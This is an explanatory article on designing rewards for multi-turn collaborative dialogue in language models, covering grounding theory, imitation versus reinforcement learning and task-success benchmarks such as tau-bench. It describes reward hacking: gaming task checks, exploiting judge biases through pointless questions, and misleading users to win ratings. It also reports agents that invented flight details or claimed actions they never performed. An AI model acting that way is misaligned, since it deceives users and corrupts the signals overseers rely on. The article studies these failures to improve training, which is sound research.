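# Rewarding collaboration in multi-turn dialogue: how the rewards are designed and how they fail

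## What does it mean to reward a conversation?

Collaborative dialogue is conversation in which the participants work towards a shared or compatible goal that neither can reach as well alone, as when a traveller talks to a booking agent or a student to a tutor. Language models now take one side of many such conversations. Developers mostly train these models to copy replies that people wrote, or to produce single replies that score well. Another approach trains them on how well the whole conversation goes, judged by whether the partners finish the task, understand each other, correct their misunderstandings and avoid wasted effort. Designers must combine all of this into one number, the reward, and the outcome of training depends heavily on how they compute it.

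Suppose a user asks an assistant, "Can you book a table for four on Friday evening?" The user doesn't mention that one of the four has coeliac disease and needs gluten-free food, or that the group has a train to catch at nine. The assistant might guess, book an Italian restaurant for eight o'clock and report the booking. It might ask whether anyone has dietary needs and whether the group must leave by a certain time. Or it might ask how many people are coming, which the user has already said.

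The hidden goal is everything the user wants from the booking, and the model can learn it only through the conversation. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, write such a goal as a function with arguments and track which arguments the user has revealed. Here the function is to book a table, and its arguments are the day, the party size, the diet and the finishing time. The opening message reveals only the day and the party size.

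### Common ground and what it costs

People face the same problem with each other, and *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) gives the standard account of how they manage it. Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that both partners have and that each takes the other to have. If the user booked through the same assistant last month and wrongly assumes that it still has the coeliac guest on record, the two lack common ground, although neither has said anything false.

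Clark and Brennan call the process of adding to common ground "grounding", and they split each contribution to a conversation into two phases. One partner presents an utterance, and the other accepts it by giving evidence of having understood it. In one recorded example, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She answers "have a car?", he says "yeah", and only then does she say no. On their analysis, he had not yet succeeded in asking her anything when he first uttered the question.

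Understanding is never perfect, so the partners aim for understanding "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". That criterion depends on the purpose. Callers to directory enquiries often repeat a telephone number back digit by digit, but people don't do this with gossip. For the restaurant, the day has to be exact, but the decor probably doesn't.

People also want positive evidence that they have been understood, not just an absence of complaints. Clark and Brennan list three common kinds: acknowledgements such as "uh huh", a relevant next turn, and continued attention. The guessed booking is a problem because it is a relevant next turn, so the user may take it as evidence that the assistant has understood the request, when it has understood only the part the user typed.

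A grounding act is any utterance that builds or checks common ground. *Conversational Grounding* (Mohapatra, Hassan and colleagues, 2024) uses the dialogue researcher David Traum's classification of seven kinds of act: initiating, continuing, acknowledging, repairing, requesting a repair, requesting an acknowledgement, and cancelling. "This Friday or next?" requests a repair because it concerns something the user has already said, while a question about diet initiates something new. Repair means noticing and correcting a misunderstanding during the conversation. In Traum's scheme, it also includes adding omitted information that changes how the listener understands the message, such as "We have a train at nine" sent after the booking. Mohapatra and colleagues also grade how firmly an exchange has grounded a piece of information. The grade is high if the listener repeats the information back,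 medium if they acknowledge or use it, and low if they simply move on.

Such acts are not the same as common ground, though reward designers may be tempted to count them. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, point out that a model trained on human text can repeat and reuse its partner's words without any shared plan or goal.

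In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) studied how pairs of people settle on a description of an object, and found that the partners repair, expand or replace a phrase until both accept it. This grounding takes work, and under their principle of least collaborative effort, partners try to minimise the combined work from the start of a contribution to its mutual acceptance. The principle differs from an older view that the speaker should craft one brief, complete utterance which the listener can understand at once. Speakers are short of time, make mistakes, and often do not know enough about the listener to get the utterance right alone. It can take less work to send something provisional and let the other person help, so on this account the user's short message is not careless.

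Clark and Brennan assign the speaker the effort of formulating and producing an utterance and the addressee the effort of receiving and understanding it, while both bear the burden of mistakes and repairs. Typing takes more effort than talking. A question about the party size makes the user read and type needlessly. The guess saves that effort now but risks a mistake later, perhaps one that nobody discovers until the four of them are at the restaurant. The principle concerns joint effort, including the effort of repair, so it favors neither asking more nor asking less in general.

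### Three signals for the same exchange

A developer could train a model on this exchange by imitation, also called supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the replies in example conversations without any signal of whether they worked. If the agents in the transcripts asked about diet, the model becomes more likely to ask about diet. If an agent booked at once because she had known the customer for years, the model learns to book at once even though it doesn't know the customer.

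A next-turn reward scores a single reply and ignores what the reply leads to. It ranks the guess above the question about diet and time, because the guess looks like a finished job and the question has produced nothing yet. A scorer that favours questions would reverse that order, but it might also favour the pointless question about party size. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) point out in *CollabLLM* that high scores at every turn need not add up to a good result. In their example, a model drafts a good introduction to an article when asked for one and a good conclusion when asked for that, but the two don't fit together.

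A conversation-level reward scores the whole conversation after it ends. If the model guesses, a user who notices the problem mentions the train and the coeliac guest, and the model cancels and books again. This takes two exchanges and wastes one booking. If the model asks about diet and time, it also books the right table in two exchanges, with nothing to cancel. Asking about party size adds no information, so the model still has to guess, and the correction comes one exchange later. A reward that only counted exchanges would give a corrected guess the same score as a good question. To separate them, it would also have to account for the wasted booking, or for the users who never noticed that anything was wrong.

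### Dialogue as a decision problem

Researchers make this precise by treating a conversation as a sequence of decisions under uncertainty. The older formalism is the Markov decision process, in which an agent observes the current state, chooses an action, moves to a new state and collects rewards. But a dialogue system cannot fully observe the state, as the review *Conversational Agents* (2022) explains, because it cannot be certain what the user wants or even, with speech, what the user said. Dialogue researchers therefore moved to the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which part of the state is hidden. *Planning and Acting under Uncertainty* (2013) applies it to spoken dialogue systems by including the user's intention in the hidden part of the state, instead of using the system's own knowledge as a substitute for it.

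Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, give a version for present-day language models. The state has two parts: the conversation history *h*, which the model can read, and the user's goal *g*, which it cannot. An action is a whole reply *y*. The model's policy is the rule that assigns probabilities to possible replies given the history. The user then answers with a message *x*, drawn from a distribution that depends on all three:

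P(*x* | *h*, *y*, *g*)

The answer is added to the history, and the cycle repeats until the conversation ends. The policy receives a reward only at the end, a number between 0 and 1 for the quality of the collaboration. Training is meant to find the policy with the highest average reward over users and goals.

The model never sees the goal *g* and can learn about it only from the user's answers, all of which the goal shapes. A POMDP describes the agent's uncertainty as a belief, a probability for each possible state, which the agent revises after each observation. Once the user mentions the nine o'clock train, the agent can rule out all goals without a deadline. A language model need not store these probabilities explicitly, but it has to do the equivalent implicitly by conditioning on the text of the history. This is hard partly because, as Wang and colleagues note, two users with the same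 goal may express it very differently.

An example with invented numbers shows how a question that earns no immediate reward can still be the best reply. Let the right table be worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and subtract 0.1 for every exchange beyond the first. Suppose that 60% of users have an unsaid constraint, that a guess always violates it, and that half of those users notice in time and correct the model. Guessing then earns 1 from the 40% without constraints, 0.9 from the 30% who correct the model and nothing from the rest, an average of 0.67. Asking about diet and time earns 0.9 from everybody, while asking about the party size and then guessing averages 0.57. If only 10% of users have an unsaid constraint, guessing averages 0.945, slightly more than asking about diet and time. Asking about diet and time has the higher average when more than about 18% of users have an unsaid constraint.

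How well such a calculation fits real conversations depends on what one assumes about the goal. *IntentRL* (2026), which trains an agent to question users before a long research task, holds the user's full intent fixed throughout the dialogue and lets the agent do nothing but ask questions. Tack and colleagues allow the goal to change. A user may reveal an argument, revise one that the model already has (Brooklyn instead of New York), or switch to a related task, such as booking the restaurant the model has just found. A model that only accumulates facts will go wrong when the user changes Friday to Saturday. The reward must also account for such changes, so Tack and colleagues score the model's last action against the goal as it stands at the final turn. Even a changing goal may be too simple an assumption, because people sometimes start with only an imprecise idea of what they need, as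 Wu and colleagues observe.

### The parts of a training system

Reinforcement learning has the model generate many complete conversations, called rollouts, and makes the choices that led to high rewards more likely. Preference optimisation instead trains the model to favour the better of two replies or conversations. The best-known algorithms are proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for the first and direct preference optimisation (DPO) for the second; Wu and colleagues use both. When the reward comes only at the end of a conversation, both approaches face the credit assignment problem of working out how much each turn contributed.

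Training requires too many conversations for people to take part in them all, so a user simulator usually takes their place. A user simulator is a language model given a goal and prompted to act as the user. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score replies or conversations. A reward model also outputs a score, but developers train it to do so on human preferences, typically using pairs of replies in which people have picked the better one.

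Each part replaces something that developers cannot easily obtain. In the restaurant example, they would like to know whether four people ate safely and caught their train, but they have only a booking record, a transcript and perhaps a rating.

### Gaming the check, the judge and the user

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving, or while harming, what the reward was meant to measure. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition, which covers the harmful case, where optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies (rules for choosing actions with some probability), two reward functions can meet this condition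 only if one of them is constant, and a constant reward gives a model nothing to learn from. The theorem does not show that training will find a harmful policy, but it does show that even a careful designer cannot write a useful proxy that is safe across all stochastic policies.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes reward hacking to the way a reward compresses many qualities into one number. Very different behaviours can then receive the same score, and training favours whichever is easiest to produce. The survey distinguishes three kinds of proxy, based on programmatic checks, AI judges and human preferences. In a conversation, these become three separate targets: the task check, the judge and the user.

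The task check is the program that determines whether the job is done. If it confirms only that a table for four is booked on Friday, the eight o'clock Italian restaurant passes. Checking diet and finishing time as well fixes that problem but leaves others. If most of the goals in the training data involve early trains and gluten-free diets, a model can book a gluten-free kitchen at six for everybody, pass nearly every time and never learn to ask users what they need. Whether that is a hack or a sensible default depends on whether real users resemble the training data. The check can't be used to tell which it is, because it scores only the final booking, not how the model arrived at it.

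A judge reads the transcript and can assess things that a booking record leaves out, such as clarity or effort. It also has biases that a model can learn to exploit during training. If an LLM judge is told to reward engagement, the model may learn to end every message with a question. This is one way a model can learn over-asking, or asking questions whose answers are already known or do not matter to the task. The party-size question might then score well because it looks collaborative. A model can exploit a reward model trained on human preferences in the same way, since the reward model may have learned to reward an authoritative tone or tidy formatting that people tended to approve of.

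Gaming the user differs from gaming a check or a judge because the user can be harmed. Suppose the reward is a rating that users give when the conversation ends. The model can tell a user on Wednesday that the kitchen cooks without gluten, without having checked, and get five stars before the user eats there on Friday. Feedback is gameable when a model can make it more positive by misleading or harming the user. Developers can rewrite a faulty check or replace a biased judge, but users cannot adjust their ratings for facts the model has kept from them.

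## Why not simply imitate good conversations?

A model that learns by imitation has no reward to hack. If a developer has thousands of transcripts in which skilled agents booked the right tables, the simplest plan is to train a model to reply as those agents did. This requires no task check, judge or user rating.

### Errors that the transcripts don't contain

During imitation training, the model predicts each reply from a history that somebody else wrote. In use, the history includes its own earlier replies. Suppose the model has a 5% chance at each turn of writing something that no agent in the data would have written. The chance that it does so at least once in an eight-turn conversation is then 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%.

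This calculation treats the turns as independent, which probably overstates how well imitation works. A model that has booked the wrong restaurant must detect the mistake, cancel the booking and start again. If the human agents rarely made that mistake, their transcripts contain few examples of how to recover from it, and the model's next reply is more likely to be wrong than its first.

In logs of real conversations, misunderstandings do tend to follow one another. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) labelled messages in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. The chance that a turn signalled a misunderstanding was 12% at the start of a conversation, but 30% when the previous turn had also signalled one. A badly worded or impossible request could cause both misunderstandings, so the first didn't necessarily cause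 the second.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested whether a model's earlier replies affect its final answer. They took finished conversations in which a model had received a task piece by piece, replaced each of its earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", left the user's messages unchanged, and had the model write the final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, the average score rose by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller sample, the gain was 0.069. It was almost the same (0.068) when they repeated the placeholder to match the length of each original reply, so a shorter history doesn't explain the gain.

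They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than when given the same task in a single message. In 63.7% of these, at least one replacement improved the result. This figure overstates the effect, since a conversation that has already failed can hardly get worse, and each one had several chances to improve. The experiment is evidence that a model's own replies can make it do worse later in a conversation, but it can't show that imitation is the cause, because the developers of these models also used other training methods.

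### Learning as an overhearer

Madureira and Schlangen (2024) argue in *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* that a model that learns from transcripts is an overhearer of every conversation in its training data. This objection would hold even if the model never made a mistake. In Clark's terminology, an overhearer follows a conversation without any right or duty to take part in it. An overhearer who is lost can only guess what the speaker meant, whereas an addressee could ask. The speakers also did not choose their words to suit what the overhearer knows.

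In their example, Bob asks Alice what she is looking at, and she says that magpies are building a nest outside. Bob could say "Awesome!", but he asks "Building what?" A transcript records his question but not what he had missed. Booking transcripts likewise omit what the agent already knew. An agent who books at once for a returning customer may have received the same opening message as an agent who asks about diet. A model can learn from the transcripts how often agents ask after such a message, but not which customers they needed to ask.

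Madureira and Schlangen tested how predictable requests for clarification are in CoDraw, a game in which one player describes a scene and the other, who cannot see it, rebuilds it from clip art. Models trained to predict when the second player will ask reached an F1 score of at most 0.41. F1 combines the share of predicted questions that were actually asked with the share of actual questions that were predicted, and a perfect score is 1. Three people then read the dialogue leading up to each of 90 moments in recorded games, saw the half-built scene and decided whether they would ask. The original player had asked in half of these cases.

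The three annotators scored 0.51 on average against the original players' decisions. The share of cases in which they asked ranged from 36% to 85%. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when two people always agree. It averaged 0.18 among the three annotators and 0.06 when the original player was included as a fourth.

The F1 scores of the people and the models are not comparable. When half of the cases are questions, asking at random half of the time scores about 0.5 and always asking scores 0.67, so the annotators did no better than chance. Over whole games, players ask in only about 11% of their messages. If the models faced questions at that rate, their score of 0.41 is well above chance. The kappa values are better evidence, although Madureira and Schlangen call this small pilot preliminary.

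The result counts against training a model to ask whenever a particular person would have asked. Madureira and Schlangen distinguish an utterance's clarification potential, which is everything a listener could ask about it, from a particular listener's clarification need. Many transcripts together may reveal the potential, but the need depends on what that listener knows. They also accept that a practical system need not ask as people do. A booking assistant should ask when the answer would change the booking, and a developer can score that without knowing what a human agent would have done. Reinforcement learning lets the model take part in conversations, but Madureira and Schlangen point out that it needs a good simulated partner, which is difficult to build for much the same reasons.

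### How training changes the number of questions

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compares models with human experts at the same points in the same conversations. The researchers took 100 conversations from each of three datasets, which covered emotional support, English lessons and persuading people to donate to charity. At each point where the supporter, teacher or persuader spoke, they had GPT-3.5 write its own message based on the conversation so far. GPT-4 then labelled the clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements in both the human and the GPT-3.5 messages.

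GPT-3.5 produced 77.5% fewer of these grounding acts than people did, on average. In the emotional-support conversations, people asked a follow-up question in 27.9% of their messages, compared with 10.8% for the model. People asked for clarification in 3.1% of their messages, and the model never did. The acts it did produce rarely came where the human experts had placed theirs. Agreement between the model and the experts, measured by kappa, averaged 0.11 for follow-up questions and almost zero for clarification, while pairs of people reached about 0.37 across the three acts in the emotional-support data.

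GPT-3.5 is out of date, but Shaikh and colleagues also examined how two stages of training affect grounding in Mistral 7B, a small open model. They first trained it by imitation on synthetic chats, then by DPO on pairs of replies, and tested ten saved versions from each stage. More imitation left its agreement with the human supporters unchanged. Agreement fell on all three acts as preference training continued, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.89. The preference data probably taught the model that answering at once is usually preferred, since 13.77% of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.35% of the rejected ones.

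Preference training had mixed effects on grounding acts. In the Mistral model, follow-up questions fell from 20.0% to 16.0% of messages, but acknowledgements rose from 12.1% to 19.1%, often in places where the human supporters had not used them. In a separate set of Llama models that learned from real human feedback, grounding acts became less frequent and matched people's use of them less closely.

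This is better evidence against rewarding single replies than against imitation. Only 11.83% of the synthetic chats contained a question from the assistant, so the imitation-only Mistral model had little grounding to copy, and its training data did not include the human supporters' own messages. Even so, it agreed with people on acknowledgements and clarification more than any other model in the comparison. When instructed to ask more, GPT-3.5 asked more follow-up questions than people did, and still mostly in different places.

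In *Navigating Rifts*, Shaikh and colleagues compare conversations between real users and models with MultiWOZ, a dataset in which a person plays the assistant. They report that people clarify three times as often as models, based on users clarifying in 6% of their turns and models in 2%. The human assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2% of their turns. Human and model assistants differed much more in how often they gave more than the user had reasonably asked for, which models did in 45% of their turns and human assistants in 5%. Even this comparison is rough, because the tasks differ between the datasets.

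They also built a test, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening messages in the WildChat logs. Depending on the message, a model should ask for clarification, ask a follow-up question or do neither. Models from 2024 and early 2025 averaged 23.23%, below the 33% expected from random choice. The models handled 96.09% of the messages that needed no question correctly, but only 2.22% of the others. Since about a quarter of the messages needed no question, a model that never asked anything would have scored about the same.

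Shaikh and colleagues chose the messages with a forecaster, a model that predicts from the opening message alone how the user will continue. The forecaster is only modestly accurate, scoring 0.61 compared with 0.5 for guessing, so they kept the cases it predicted correctly and most confidently. Llama 3.1 8B scored 54.48% when a similar forecaster triggered an instruction to ask the right kind of question. Part of that gain must come from using nearly the same forecaster to select the test and to help the model pass it.

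### The same task, in one message or several

If models rarely ask questions, they should do badly when users reveal what they want a little at a time. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi et al., 2025) tested this by splitting complete instructions into pieces. In one of the original problems, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The numbers follow in later messages, with at most one new piece in each, so a model that answers the first message has to invent them.

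Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and summaries. Average performance fell by 39% when models received an instruction in pieces over several turns instead of all at once. Models kept 95.1% of their original performance when they received all the pieces in one message, so the rewording of the instruction was not the main cause of the drop. Splitting an instruction into just two pieces lowered performance in both models tested that way.

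They ran each instruction ten times and separated two quantities. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of the scores, roughly how well the model does on a good run. Unreliability is the gap between the 90th and the 10th percentile:

*U* = percentile₉₀(*S*) − percentile₁₀(*S*)

Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. The models could often still solve the task, but they might succeed on an instruction in one conversation and fail on it in the next. Laban and colleagues trace the failures to models answering too early, guessing missing details, and building on their own wrong answers. One of their controls supports the last explanation. GPT-4o scored 90.9% when it received all the pieces in one message, but only 76.6% when the user repeated them all at the end of a conversation that also contained its earlier attempts.

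Newer models still show the loss. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on adapted versions of 414 of these tasks. Average accuracy was 91.73% when the task came in one message and 55.43% when it was spread over several. In programming, the gap has nearly gone for some models. Gemini scored 99% both ways, and Luna scored 96% with one message and 93% with several. On database queries, Luna fell from 94% to 43%. But five of the eight models, from a 26-billion-parameter open model to Claude Sonnet 5, solved either 45 or 46 of the 107 database tasks when they were given in pieces, which suggests that the test's format may cap the score.

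In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li and colleagues found that the size of the loss also varied with the task and the model, and that good results in one message did not predict good results over several. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that Luna loses only 5.4 points out of 100 on average when it answers questions using document search.

Extra conversation can itself reduce accuracy. When Chen and colleagues' simulated user asked two extra questions about a requirement without changing it, average accuracy fell by another 4.43 points, and Gemini's programming score dropped from 99% to 68%. A reward that simply increased with the number of grounding acts could therefore make the final answer worse.

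These simulations are easier than real conversations in some ways and harder in others. Laban and colleagues note that their simulated user always supplies all the information eventually, which real users may not. But the simulated user reveals at most one piece per message, so a model that asks about diet and finishing time together cannot get both answers at once. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the problem to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, rather than to a lack of ability. The small fall in aptitude fits that view, but the effect of the models' own earlier replies suggests that misreading the user is only part of the cause.

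Chen and colleagues reduced the accuracy lost when a task is spread over several messages. They did this without a reward, by changing what the model imitates. The student model reads the full conversation and writes its own final answer. A frozen copy of the same model, the teacher, reads the complete task in one message. At each word of the student's answer, training moves the student's probabilities for the next word closer to the teacher's. The student therefore learns from conversations that contain its own earlier replies, which ordinary imitation never provides. Accuracy rose by an average of 10.81 points across four models. But the method trains only the final answer, so it doesn't teach the model to ask for missing information.

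### Imitating only the conversations that worked

Developers can also improve imitation by discarding failed conversations and training on the rest, if they can check how each conversation ended. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in *LOGIGEN* with 20,000 customer-service conversations. Each task came with company rules, a database and the exact contents the database should have at the end. The language model DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer, and a version of it with extended reasoning played the agent. The researchers kept only conversations that ended with the correct database contents, and trained two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, to copy the agent.

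Much of the case against human transcripts doesn't apply to such data. Many of the tasks involve refused actions or mistaken customers, so the agent has to recover from these problems, and the student can learn how. The agent also decided what to do from the same rules, database results and messages that the student sees, and had no private history with the customer to draw on.

Zeng and colleagues trained the same two models a second way, first by imitation on only about 3,000 conversations and then by reinforcement learning. They rewarded the model when its actions brought the database to the required state, and penalised individual turns that set back progress towards that state. They tested all versions on tau2-bench, where success is also measured by the final state. Its tasks simulate customer service for a shop, an airline and a telecoms company.

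| Training | 8B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released Qwen3 model | 30.8% | 40.7% |
| Imitation of about 3,000 successful conversations | 53.5% | 62.7% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 71.8% | 79.5% |
| Imitation of 20,000 successful conversations | 72.1% | 77.5% |

With enough verified conversations, imitation did about as well as reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised the larger model's average by two points and the smaller model's not at all, even though the smaller model gained 5.4 points in the shop tasks and lost 6.8 in the airline tasks. Each figure averages only four runs, so differences of a point or two mean little. But models that had imitated only 3,000 conversations gained 17 to 18 points from reinforcement learning, enough in this experiment to make up for having about 17,000 fewer examples.

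The comparison does not isolate the effect of having a reward, because the final-state check that supplied the reward also selected the conversations for imitation. Training by imitation also relied much more on help from a stronger model. The reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 80.4% on the same test, and a developer working at the frontier may have no better model to copy. Reinforcement learning used far more computation. It ran for 1,000 steps with eight attempts at each task, which makes 512,000 conversations if every step covered 64 tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 also played the user in both training and testing, so the scores may not carry over to other users. A cleaner experiment would apply reinforcement learning to the model already trained to imitate all 20,000 conversations.

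Filtering by success also keeps examples of a worse strategy when that strategy sometimes succeeds. In the invented restaurant example, guessing led to the right table for 70% of users, including those who had to correct the model, while asking about diet and time did so for all of them. Suppose the recorded agent guesses half of the time. Out of 100 conversations, the filter keeps 35 with guesses and 50 with questions, so a model that imitates them will ask in 59% of cases, although asking every time would give more users the right table. The model learns to imitate even the guesses that were right by luck and those that led to a wasted booking before the user corrected them. If the developer lets the new model hold conversations, filters them and trains again, the share of questions rises to 67%. Each further round raises it again, but by then the developer is using the outcome of the model's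 own conversations as a reward.

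## How is joint task success turned into a reward?

Once developers use the outcome of a conversation as a reward, they have to decide what counts as a good outcome and how much effort it is worth. Researchers on spoken dialogue systems faced this question long before large language models. In *Transferable Dialogue Systems and User Simulators*, Tseng, Dai and colleagues (2021) describe the common practice, which is to reward a successful conversation and subtract a small penalty for every turn:

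reward = bonus × success − cost × number of turns

Success is 1 or 0. Suppose booking the right table earns a bonus of 20 and each turn subtracts 1. A hurried policy asks almost no questions, finishes in 2 turns and books the right table 70% of the time, so it earns 0.70 × 20 − 2 = 12 on average. A careful policy takes 8 turns and succeeds 95% of the time, so it earns 0.95 × 20 − 8 = 11. Training on this reward favours the hurried policy, although it fails six times as often.

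The careful policy earns more only if the bonus is above 24 or the penalty per turn is below about 0.83. The designer has to choose these values without guidance from the formula. Six extra messages are worthwhile if they prevent a meal that makes a guest ill, but not if the user just wants a coffee nearby.

### Fitting the weights to user satisfaction

Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, proposed estimating the weights from users' ratings:

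Performance = α · N(κ) − Σᵢ wᵢ · N(cᵢ)

Here κ measures task success, each cᵢ is a cost, such as the number of utterances or repairs, and α and the wᵢ are weights. The function N subtracts a measure's average from it and divides by its standard deviation, which puts success and the costs on the same scale.

To measure success, the evaluator lists the facts that the partners must exchange. For a train enquiry, these are the departure city, the arrival city, the part of the day and the departure time. After a set of conversations, the evaluator compares the values exchanged with the correct ones:

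κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the share of values that match, and P(E) is the share that would match by chance. An uncorrected misunderstanding lowers κ, while a repaired one adds to the costs. Users rate their satisfaction, and a linear regression finds the weights on κ and the costs that best predict their ratings.

Walker and colleagues illustrate the method with invented data from 16 users of two train-timetable agents. Agent A is more successful, with an average κ of 0.83 against 0.66 for Agent B. But its conversations contain an average of 27 repair utterances, against about 10 for Agent B. The regression gives success a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78. Agent A's success adds about 0.10 to its score and its repairs subtract about 0.54, for a total of −0.44, while Agent B scores 0.44. The less successful agent again scores higher, this time because the users minded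 repairs so much. With so few users, the difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Walker and colleagues designed the formula for evaluation, and it would be risky as a training reward. In their example, the regression drops the number of utterances because it is largely redundant with the number of repairs (the correlation is 0.91). The resulting reward would not penalize extra utterances unless they were repairs, so training on it could break the correlation that justified leaving length out. They also advise caution in applying fitted weights to other agents, and a model in training becomes a slightly different agent with every update.

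They also acknowledge that κ gives no extra credit for a better solution, such as an express train instead of a local one. The review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) reports that evaluators now use PARADISE much less, because more sophisticated chatbots are too complex for it to assess well.

### Rules for good turns

To ease the credit assignment problem, Tseng and colleagues wrote rules that reward individual turns. They trained a booking system and a user simulator together on tasks from MultiWOZ. The system earned a positive reward for asking about a detail for the first time, offering a suitable hotel or restaurant, or correctly answering everything the user had asked about it. Any other turn earned a negative reward. The simulator's own rules rewarded giving new information, asking about something new or answering the system correctly.

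After imitation alone, 58.0% of conversations between the system and the simulator succeeded. Training both by reinforcement learning raised this to 71.6% with the success reward and 73.0% with the turn rewards. When Tseng and colleagues trained only the system, the success reward did slightly better, at 70.7% compared with 70.3% for the turn rewards.

These rules barely measure collaboration. The system earns a reward the first time it asks about the party size, even if the user has already given it. An acknowledgement or a second check on an earlier answer meets none of the three conditions, so it earns a penalty however useful it is.

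### Comparing the database with a target

Current booking and customer-service agents act on a database, so a program can check what they did there. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built the best-known test of this kind, the predecessor of tau2-bench, with 115 tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline. A language model plays the customer, and the reward is the product of two checks:

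*r* = *r*(action) × *r*(output)

The first check is 1 if the final database is identical to the target. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required text. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If the shop can do only the return or only the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if it returns the bottle, changes nothing else, and mentions both 54.04 and 41.64.

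This check works only if each task has a single correct result. Yao and colleagues therefore wrote the customer's identity, wishes and preferences into the instructions, tested them with GPT-4 Turbo, and revised them until they found no ambiguity. The customer's second choice is part of the target because the task writers anticipated it. If a customer reasonably changes her mind in a way that the instructions don't cover, an agent that does what she now asks fails the check.

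Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MUA-RL*, used these tasks to train models, with GPT-4o as the customer. They kept the database check but dropped the required text because they found it interfered with learning to use the tools. In the water-bottle task, the model could then earn the full reward without telling the customer how much she could save. They argue that an all-or-nothing reward for the outcome leaves less room for reward hacking than rewards for correctly formatted tool calls, which a model can collect without finishing the task. They are right about formatting rewards, but the outcome check also has loopholes.

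If a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the agent should refuse, so the database should stay unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. GPT-4o passed about 35% of the airline tasks in Yao and colleagues' original experiments. A reward that checks only the database can't distinguish an agent that looks up the ticket and explains the rule from one that never replies. Requiring the agent's replies to include certain text helps only if that text is hard to produce by accident. If the required text is as short as "4", an agent can pass by sending the customer all the data it has.

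The check also fails agents that solve the task in a way its designers did not foresee. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had three experts review 496 attempts at tasks from four tests of tool use, including the shop section of tau2-bench. The experts disagreed with the automatic verdict in 92 cases, or 18.5%. On the tests that use programmatic checks, the causes included wrong answer keys and comparisons that rejected harmless differences in the database. The appendix to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes a similar review of tau-bench's airline tasks, in which people and language models looked for failed runs where the agent had followed the rules and reasonably served the customer. Because this review covered only failed runs, it could not find runs that passed when they should have failed.

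In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on tau-bench and had GPT-5 judge each conversation on six points: whether the agent obeyed the company's rules, described them correctly, did what it claimed to have done, reported data accurately, respected the user's wishes and answered the user's questions. They call a success corrupt if it fails on any of the six. About 27% of GPT-5's successes were corrupt, as were up to 78% of Mistral's.

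| Shop tasks | Passed the usual check | Also met all six conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% |

In the airline tasks, Mistral miscalculated refunds and invented flight details, and GPT-5 repeatedly promised to carry out an action the user had confirmed but then didn't do it. In such cases, the database can match the target even though the user was given false information. Cao and colleagues read all 131 corrupt successes in the airline tasks and agreed with the judge on about 94% of them. This confirms that most of the violations were real, but it doesn't show that they were serious, because a slightly wrong description of a rule counts as much as a forbidden refund.

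Zeng and colleagues prevent some of these violations by writing company rules into the database, which rejects forbidden changes. But database constraints can't stop an agent from telling a customer something false. Cao and colleagues also found successes that were pure luck, in which the simulated customer approved a change and ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could make the change.

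Despite these problems, researchers still normally report tau-bench results using the final database alone, according to *A Matter of TASTE* (2026). This leaves out efficiency and interaction quality. People's ratings of such conversations are largely unrelated to the tau-bench reward.

### Scoring a finished product

Many conversations produce a document, a program or an answer instead of a change to a database. The developer can extract the final version and score it against a reference solution, as Wu and colleagues do for one part of CollabLLM's reward. The scoring method determines how far a good solution can differ from the reference without losing points. A program can pass its tests even if its code looks nothing like the reference, but a score based on shared words marks down a good article that uses different words.

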